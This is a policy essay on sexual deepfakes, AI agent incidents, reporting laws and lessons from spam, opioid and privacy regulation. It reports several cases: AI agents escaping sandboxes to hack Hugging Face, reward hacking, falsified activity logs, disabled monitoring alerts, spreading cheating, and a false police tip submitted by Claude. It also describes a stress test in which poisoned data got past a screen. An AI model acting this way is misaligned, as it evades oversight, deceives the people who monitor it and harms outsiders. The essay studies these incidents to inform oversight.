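Watermarks and labels guard against deception, but sexual deepfakes can humiliate someone even when nobody is deceived. The Grok episode is close to a natural experiment because Grok's own account posted the pictures, often in reply to a public request. Anyone who saw them there knew that AI had made them, and a law requiring watermarks or labels could not have made this clearer. One woman who replied to a picture of herself objected to the lack of consent rather than to any deception, writing "I didn't give you my permission".

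Deception does matter in some cases. If a blackmailer threatens to send a fake nude to someone's employer, a reliable mark could help the victim prove that it is fake. It could also help investigators. Chiu told Mantzarlis that victims have almost no legal recourse, partly because they can rarely find out which website made an image. They could learn this from a hidden mark that identified the generator. But a nudify service has a strong incentive to leave out such a mark, and a service that ignores laws against its main product is unlikely to obey a law requiring one.

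### Offenders beyond the reach of both

Someone who runs an open-weight image model at home can switch off its filters or retrain it on sexual images. Filtering the original training data makes this harder, but nude photographs are easy to find, unlike much of the data needed for dangerous biology.

Criminal law still applies to that person, but someone has to discover the offence, which is most likely when the image spreads among people who know the victim. ABC17 News' *San Francisco goes after websites that make AI deepfake nudes* reports that a juvenile court in southern Spain sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation for fake nudes of their classmates, while the tool they had used stayed online. An anonymous offender in another country is much harder to find.

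Police can get more leads when an image generator is hosted, because the host can report its users. According to Techdirt, American police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. Someone who makes this material with a downloaded model has no host to report them.

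## Training and outside scrutiny as answers to misbehaving AI agents

The law can try to deter people who want sexual deepfakes, but an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, can cause harm even when nobody asked for it. A fine can't deter a model, so institutional fixes target its developer. They include outside investigation, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and liability for damage. The technical fix is to train the model to stay within its instructions and to test whether it does.

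### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no employee had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test.

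That account and OpenAI's longer technical report, both published on 26 August, describe several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents' messages to one another and forbidden internet access | Security leaders still didn't see the significance in early July |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to the cybersecurity tests and advised that there was no need to stop them |
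| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal server | Staff secured the server, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert led to agents inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies matched | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

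The victim announced the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, and about seven weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw something wrong. The monitoring software worked on 27 June, and staff identified the right tests but let them run. Some DNA suppliers made the same kind of mistake when they recognised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus and shipped them anyway. A rule that staff must stop any test whose agents leave their sandbox might have helped OpenAI, whereas a more sensitive detector wouldn't have.

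Training contributed to the problem. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe its systems became more common during a training run that fed into the main model behind the attack. Some of these attempts earned a reward, which made the model more likely to repeat them. The test also made matters worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some of them were probably impossible. Removing such tasks, or rewarding an agent for reporting that it is stuck, would be an easy technical fix, though it wouldn't help with a model that cheats on difficult but solvable tasks.

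OpenAI had also left out its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. There are good reasons to measure full abilities, but doing so without safeguards means relying entirely on the sandbox.

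### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the company confirmed METR's.

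The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. All the cases they saw were small and easy to notice. Still, developers rely on these records to monitor agents, so more skilful falsification would weaken both internal checks and any outside review.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, including its dates, which excluded the agents' earlier activity in training and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded OpenAI's response, its planned repairs and the effectiveness of its safeguards, according to Greenblatt's summary. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, though the investigators say the report notes any redaction important to their conclusions. They spent six days on the premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

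METR took no payment, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less need to worry about future invitations.

METR has since asked companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

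California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used the state's legal powers to open a formal investigation in August and subpoena OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, nearly four months after it disclosed its role. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of refusing to describe those incidents in detail and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

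These are the state's allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the state's account is right, the two kinds of inquiry produced different information: METR got more than a thousand unredacted transcripts about one incident because OpenAI wanted its help, while the state learned of dozens of other incidents but little about what happened in them.

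OpenAI made its first repairs in response to its alert of 19 July and Hugging Face's disclosure, not because of either inquiry. It blocked the test on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the main model by 25 July, four days before METR's team arrived. It also cut the sandboxes off from outside networks. The outside review may have improved the later repairs, which include more isolated sandboxes and much more monitoring of the models' written reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of whether these later repairs work.

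### A false tip to the police

Anthropic itself discovered, though slowly, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it reported them on 9 October 2026. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved homicide, contained a police tip form. Claude filled it in, writing that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

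According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. Anthropic could forbid that too, but no list will cover everything an agent might do on a random page. Training is the more promising fix for this kind of failure, because a well-trained model should recognise an invented witness statement as harmful without a rule about forms.

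Claude submitted the tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, 83 days before Anthropic's public report. The police system marked it as spam, so nobody investigated it, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Outside scrutiny could hardly have been faster, because the tip gave the police no reason to suspect an AI company and only Anthropic had the records linking it to Claude. A duty to review such records promptly and inform the people affected would therefore have been more useful than an outside investigation.

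Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This organisational fix works regardless of the model's tendencies, and the company could apply it at once. But it doesn't change Claude, and it makes the tests less like customers' use of the model. It also doesn't cover all the reported conduct, since Claude had worked around website restrictions in ordinary internal use as well as in tests (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

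Anthropic had also reported earlier cases in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It had judged this misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack. That may be true of hacking, but the task that led to the false police tip involved no attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects an agent trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. Such a classifier would probably have missed the tip, because Claude already had permission to use the internet and filled in an ordinary form.

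### When a company controls the evidence

In a third case, an outside reviewer checked a company's account of its own progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

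Safety assessments go out of date sooner when models improve faster. If models improve twice as fast, a three-month-old assessment is about as outdated as a six-month-old one used to be. A company that underestimates how fast its models are improving will therefore test too rarely, even if each test is good.

METR published its correction about three months after the risk report. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests METR's work may have contributed, but Anthropic said it based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

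Readers can't check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company argued that publishing it could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help anyone trying to do the same. A regulator could read the evidence in confidence, so the public wouldn't have to depend on one non-profit that needs the company's cooperation.

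### Cheating that spreads and data that passes inspection

The Hugging Face agents shared cheating methods with each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 later experiments on how easily such behaviour spreads, using six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat succeed. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

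Testing agents one at a time can therefore greatly underestimate how often they cheat in a group. Suppose each agent has ten neighbours and a 2 per cent chance of cheating unprompted, independently of the others. The chance that at least one neighbour cheats is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. If agents with a cheating neighbour then cheat 44 per cent of the time, the overall rate rises to about 10 per cent after one round. That is five times the rate expected from testing single agents, and later rounds would raise it further.

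Vaid's result also counts against relying on catching and rejecting cheating to deter other agents. This deters people who fear the same treatment, but the agents seem to have learned more from the example of cheating than from its rejection. Keeping agents from seeing one another's work is probably safer, but it gives up the advantages of teamwork, and agents may find another way to communicate, as OpenAI discovered.

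A developer or outside auditor could also inspect a model's training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) tested whether harmful data could get past such an inspection. The Anthropic researchers told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave, and let Claude practise against a safety screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

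Claude was following instructions in this stress test, so the result doesn't show that models sabotage training data on their own. The target model was also much smaller than a commercial one. But the finding matters for audit design, because an auditor who only reads the data could approve every document and still miss the problem. Testing the trained model as well gives auditors a second chance to catch it, and limiting how often anyone can run data through the screen makes it harder to learn what gets through.

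### Reporting duties and their gaps

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, and the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now require developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU code is voluntary, but it describes how to meet binding duties in the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
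|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

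Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European code goes further than SB 53 on outside scrutiny because it generally calls for independent evaluators to test a model. A company can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

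California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the first large incident, the Hugging Face break-in, as Pho (2026) explains in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake. The EU's rules may have a different gap, because they apply to models on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the attack.

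GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state verifies their claims. The state can't verify much about an incident that the company has no duty to report. SB 53 does require regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, which might have given officials an earlier view of OpenAI's tests. But those summaries are limited by what the company knows, and OpenAI's own security leaders didn't understand the agents' activity in early July.

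Whistleblowers could fill part of this gap. In late May, someone at OpenAI had seen what the agents were doing. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is protected. The new protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who came across the agents' messages while repairing a server might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of illegal conduct.

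The legislature also dropped provisions on liability after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). Bonta's suit instead invokes California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than AI. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be only $200,000, though the court could count far more violations if it treated each misled customer separately. More importantly, the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

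SB 53's maximum penalty is also modest, at $1 million per violation. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The European maximum is at least 15 times as large for any company of that size. By the standard model of deterrence, a company that expected to lose more than $1 million by interrupting a training run would need another reason to comply, such as its reputation or the threat of a suit like Bonta's.

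California has started to fix its law. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards. The state took four months to reach the planning stage of a general rule, compared with the five days OpenAI took to shut down the model.

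### Promises that depend on rivals

Before these laws, companies had promised to manage the same risks voluntarily. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and co-authors, 2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the American government in 2023. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

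The scores are based on what companies disclose, so a company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret would score badly. Disclosure is also limited evidence of safety, since the highest-scoring company's agents broke into Hugging Face a year later. A second set of promises, made around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, was simpler to check. Twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, and METR counted 12 that had done so by late 2025.

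Some of these frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

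Such a clause makes some sense for deliberate misuse, since an attacker refused by one company's model can use a rival's. That reasoning mostly fails for misbehaving agents, because each company's agents add to the total harm. If a rival's agents break into one company, it is no less harmful for OpenAI's agents to break into another. Letting a company relax containment or monitoring because a competitor had done so would increase the total number of incidents.

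SB 53 only partly prevents this. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but they write the frameworks themselves and can include a marginal-risk clause. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Public promises can still have legal force. Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. If that argument succeeds, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. A law that sets minimum duties would remove the incentive to promise less.

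Federal requirements have been less durable than the companies' own frameworks. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. State legislatures later passed statutes, which are harder to undo than an executive order.

### Can scrutiny remove a fault?

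Critics of these institutional fixes can reply that scrutiny finds faults but does not remove them. METR could describe how the agents cheated, but only OpenAI could retrain its models. Although developers have known about reward hacking for a decade, OpenAI still found it in all current frontier models. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

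Retraining requires someone to understand the fault, but some other remedies don't. OpenAI contained the July incident by shutting the model down, weeks before it published an explanation of the model's behaviour. Anthropic cut off internet access while it was still checking its monitoring. Both measures gave up some useful work for certainty, and any manager with the authority could have ordered them earlier. An institution can help by giving someone that authority and requiring them to use it when agents leave their permitted environment.

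Better training would still be preferable because it can prevent harm without stopping useful work. It is also the only one of these fixes that remains in a model when its developer publishes the weights, though anyone who downloads them can train the good behaviour away. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. When they do, investigators will be able to examine the developers that publish these models but not most of the people running them, and no company will be able to shut down every copy.

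## Evidence from spam, opioid pills and browser privacy

Few AI rules are old enough for researchers to tell whether they reduce harm, but efforts to curb spam, opioid misuse and online tracking have longer records. For spam and opioid misuse, researchers have measured what a technical fix and an institutional fix each achieved. For online tracking, they can compare nearly the same technical signal with and without legal backing.

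### Spam filters and the CAN-SPAM Act

In 2003, about 45 per cent of all email was spam. Mail providers already used filters to block or set aside suspicious messages. Congress added an institutional fix, the CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on 1 January 2004. The Act allowed bulk commercial email but required senders to write honest subject lines, give a postal address and let people unsubscribe.

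Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, looked for the law's effect in nearly 2.1 million messages sent between 1998 and 2008 to addresses set up only to attract spam. The monthly volume of spam showed no break when the Act took effect, and neither did the share of messages that offered a way to unsubscribe or gave a postal address. The share with a subject line related to the message fell by about 9 percentage points, though the software that judged subject lines often disagreed with a human reader. Spam was growing quickly throughout the period, which could have hidden a small effect.

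Most spammers ignored the law. The security company MX Logic found that 97 per cent of unsolicited commercial email broke it in 2004, Government Technology reports. Kigerl cites a smaller check in which compliance fell from 14.3 per cent six months after the law took effect to 5.7 per cent two years later. Both counts cover only unsolicited email, so they don't show whether the law changed how ordinary shops email their own customers.

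Spammers had little reason to comply. One operation that Kigerl mentions found a buyer for only one message in 12.5 million, so it depended on enormous volume. Spammers mostly sent their messages from hijacked computers, so they were hard to trace. The honest subject line and fixed address that Congress required would also have made their messages easier for mail providers to filter.

Filters didn't stop people from sending spam either, but they kept most of it out of inboxes. By 2009, Microsoft put spam at 97 per cent of all email. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. At a 97 per cent share, an unfiltered inbox would contain about 32 spam messages for every wanted one. A filter that caught 99.9 per cent of the spam would leave about one spam message for every 31 wanted ones. Google's figure is self-reported and doesn't show how much wanted mail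 the filter blocks by mistake.

Technical fixes worked against email spam, largely because mail providers were well placed to use them. A provider sees every message before the customer does, can update its filter the same day, and loses customers if the filter is bad.

Pressure on the spammers' suppliers also worked, at least for a while. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled large networks of hijacked computers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once, then recovered over the following months. Payments were a narrower bottleneck, because finding another bank is harder for a spammer than renting another server. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods from websites that spammers advertised, and found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the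 medicines, replica goods and software on offer.

Lawsuits may also have reduced spam temporarily. MessageLabs, a filtering company cited by Pew Research Center, saw spam drop from 94 to 74 per cent of email between July and November 2004, with dips that seemed to follow publicised cases. Institutional fixes therefore did better when they targeted identifiable companies and people than when they set rules for anonymous senders.

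The comparison with AI is weakest where a single failure can be disastrous. A missed advertisement wastes a few seconds, so a spam filter that misses one in a thousand is excellent. The same miss rate might be unacceptable for requests to help make a pathogen. Spam filters also protect the recipient without restricting the sender's tools, so their success is better evidence for defences outside an AI model than for refusal training.

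### A pill that is harder to crush

OxyContin, a painkiller from Purdue Pharma, releases an opioid slowly over 12 hours. Crushing the original pill released the whole dose at once, which made the pill popular for misuse and especially dangerous. In 2010, Purdue replaced it with a version that is hard to crush or dissolve. This was a technical fix because it worked regardless of what the user intended.

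Purdue's new pill worked as designed. Misuse reported in a national survey fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014, although some users learned to defeat the design by baking, freezing or soaking the pill.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, examined what those users did next. The new pill reached the whole country at once, so no state could serve as a control group. But misuse had ranged from 0.26 per cent of people in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island, and the change should have mattered most where misuse was common. The study therefore compared deaths in high-misuse and low-misuse states before and after 2010.

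Before the change, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse had almost no relation to its rate of heroin deaths. From the following year, heroin deaths rose fastest in the states that had misused OxyContin most. For each percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, compared with a national rate of 1.0 in 2010. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill may explain as much as 80 per cent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

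The study found no effect on total overdose deaths, because changes in deaths from heroin and from other opioids largely offset each other. The estimates for other opioids are imprecise, so the new pill may have somewhat raised or lowered total deaths. The evidence for a rise in heroin deaths is more convincing. The rise remains after accounting for state drug policies, and general painkiller misuse doesn't predict it in the same way. Purdue was also the only legal producer, so no competitor could supply the old pill, and the remaining explanation is that users switched drugs.

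### Doctors who have to check

The institutional fix was the prescription drug monitoring programme, a state database that shows a doctor which opioids a patient has already received. It is mainly meant to prevent "doctor shopping", in which a patient collects prescriptions from several doctors. Some states required doctors to check the database, while others made it optional.

Buchmueller and Carey (2017) compared these policies in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. By the end of 2013, ten states required checks in at least some circumstances. In those states, relative to others, the share of Medicare patients who got opioids from five or more prescribers fell by 8 per cent, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15 per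 cent. Voluntary databases had no measurable effect.

Doctors hardly used the prescription databases when they were voluntary. A year after Florida's began, fewer than one doctor in ten had created a login. When New York made checks mandatory in 2013, daily searches rose from under 400 to more than 40,000. The software mattered only once a law made people use it. The new pill didn't need doctors' cooperation in this way, which fits Sarewitz and Nelson's rule that a technological fix should itself contain the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution.

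Patients could also get around mandatory checks by going out of state. Residents of states that required the checks got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, whose databases were rarely connected. Opioid poisonings fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Monitoring probably also pushed some people to heroin. NBER's *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022) summarises a study by Simone Balestra and co-authors of monitoring programmes, including voluntary ones. Deaths from common prescription opioids fell by 7 per cent, but a rise in deaths from heroin and fentanyl fully offset that decline. The researchers estimate that one in six people who lost access to prescription opioids started using heroin.

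KC, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Electronic prescription monitoring and the opioid epidemic*, looked specifically at mandatory checks. Prescriptions fell by 6.1 per cent, while heroin deaths rose by 50.1 per cent, or 6.37 per million people a year. The rise wasn't statistically significant in states with better access to addiction treatment, less heroin or less dependence on painkillers to begin with.

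The evidence isn't entirely consistent. The Rheumatologist reports that a study led by the health economist Mir Ali found no increase in the number of people starting heroin after states introduced monitoring. States adopted different programmes at different times, often alongside other drug policies, so the programmes' effects are harder to isolate than those of the sudden change to one company's pill. But on the balance of these studies, both fixes reduced the behaviour they targeted, and much of the benefit was lost because users switched to other drugs.

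The opioid case is an imperfect comparison for AI because many people who were dependent on opioids kept looking for a supply to avoid withdrawal. A person refused by a chatbot faces no such pressure, and a curious or impulsive user may give up. A committed attacker is more likely to look for a substitute.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a browser setting that asked websites, with every page visit, not to track the user. Within a few years of its introduction, every major browser offered it, but websites could ignore it. California required them only to disclose whether they complied. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the setting's low adoption among websites to the lack of a legal duty to obey it.

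Global Privacy Control (GPC) works in almost the same way. The browser adds a line to each request telling the website not to sell or share the user's personal information. The main difference is that businesses covered by California's privacy law have to obey it. By November 2025, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey had also made it binding, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025).

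Several studies have sent the signal to large numbers of websites and checked how they responded. A website that accepts an opt-out is supposed to record it in a short code, called a privacy string, that advertisers on the page can read. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) gives the most recent figures.

| Date of test | Websites counted | Share that registered the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
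| August 2022 | Sites with a "Do Not Sell" link | 12% |
| December 2023 | Sites that sell or share data and use a privacy string | 44% |
| April 2024 | Sites that sell or share data and use a privacy string | 45% |
| August 2025 | Sites with the advertising industry's newest string | 47% |

The first figure comes from an earlier study that Hausladen and colleagues cite, and the last from Aziz and Wilson. The samples differ, so part of the jump after 2022 comes from a change in what researchers counted. The percentages for 2023 and 2024 exclude sites with no privacy string, which made up about two-thirds of the sites that Hausladen and colleagues identified as selling or sharing data.

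Registering an opt-out also doesn't guarantee that tracking stops. Aziz and Wilson found that 82.7 per cent of advertisers never received either of the industry's standard codes. They also counted tracking pixels, which are invisible images that report a visit to an advertiser. Among websites that used the codes, 57 to 64 per cent loaded fewer pixels after an opt-out, depending on the method, but only 5 to 7 per cent stopped loading all of them. Some of the remaining data sharing may be legal, because California lets a website keep using contractors that promise not to use the data for their own purposes.

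The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked* reports on another, harsher audit, in which the company webXray found Google ignoring opt-outs 86 per cent of the time. Pixel Envy notes that webXray markets its auditing tool to lawyers who bring privacy cases, so it has an interest in finding violations.

Enforcement has been modest. The Record lists penalties of $1.2 million against the cosmetics chain Sephora in 2022 and $2.75 million against Disney in February 2026. California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation in 2025. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale, survey finds* (2026) reports webXray's estimate that fining every violator it found could bring in billions of dollars. The standard model of deterrence predicts patchy compliance when so few violators pay fines.

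Most websites ignored Do Not Track, while perhaps half of the better-equipped ones register GPC, and the law seems to be the reason. The size of the improvement is uncertain because nobody measured compliance with Do Not Track in the same way. AI labels have a similar history, in that some platforms could read provenance metadata for years without showing it to anyone. The comparison is limited, though, because GPC carries one simple instruction that the user wants delivered, while someone trying to deceive has a strong reason to remove a watermark.

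### What AI researchers have borrowed

Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) apply this history to AI in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*. They argue that Do Not Track failed because it relied on self-regulation, and that the technical and legal parts of a privacy signal should develop together. They built eight prototypes that include a user's privacy choices with the messages AI agents send to one another and to other software.

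Agents make this harder because they have no equivalent of the browser, a single place that can attach the signal to every request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to book a trip. That agent passes the user's name and dates to a travel agent, which passes them to a hotel agent and a booking system. The user may know about only the first agent. California will require every browser to include GPC from 2027, and that rule has to cover only the few companies that make browsers. A similar rule for agents would have to cover every company in the chain.

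Narayanan and Kapoor use email security to argue for defences outside the model, but they rely on the information available to a mail scanner, not on the record of the CAN-SPAM Act. The opioid history seems to have had little influence on the AI debate, although it provides the best measurements of what happens when people can switch to a substitute.

### Displacement when the substitute keeps improving

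Drug-policy experts call this kind of switching the "balloon" effect, the American Economic Association explains, because pressure in one place makes the problem reappear in another. A simple formula shows when it cancels a fix. Suppose a share *s* of the people whom the fix stops move to a substitute, and the substitute does *r* times as much harm. The fix then removes

1 − *sr*

of the harm those people would have caused. If one in six switches, as Balestra and co-authors estimated for heroin, the benefit disappears once the substitute is six times as harmful. A minority of switchers can therefore undo a fix that works on everyone else.

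For AI misuse, the obvious substitute for a well-defended hosted model is an open-weight one. It is usually less capable, so *r* is probably below 1 at first. If 60 per cent of refused attackers switch to an open-weight model that is 30 per cent as useful to them, the refusals still prevent 82 per cent of the harm. Once an open-weight model matches the hosted one, the refusals prevent only the 40 per cent that would have come from attackers who gave up.

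The same calculation applies to identity checks, since a rejected applicant can download the same model. Displacement gives the advantage to whichever fix also reaches the substitute, whether that fix is technical or institutional. Neither Purdue nor the monitoring databases had any control over heroin, and an AI company has none over a competitor's published weights. A DNA supplier that screens orders is better placed, because an attacker who changes models still needs the DNA.

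The analogy is weakest on speed. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months, so *r* can rise from a small fraction to nearly 1 within a year. Alpert and colleagues needed three years of death data after the new pill's launch to measure its effect, and published their results eight years after the launch. Three years after California's first penalty, the opt-out signal was still failing on about half of the websites with the newest privacy string. If the lag between open-weight and closed models stayed the same, open-weight developers would catch up with five or six successive levels of closed-model hacking ability in three years.
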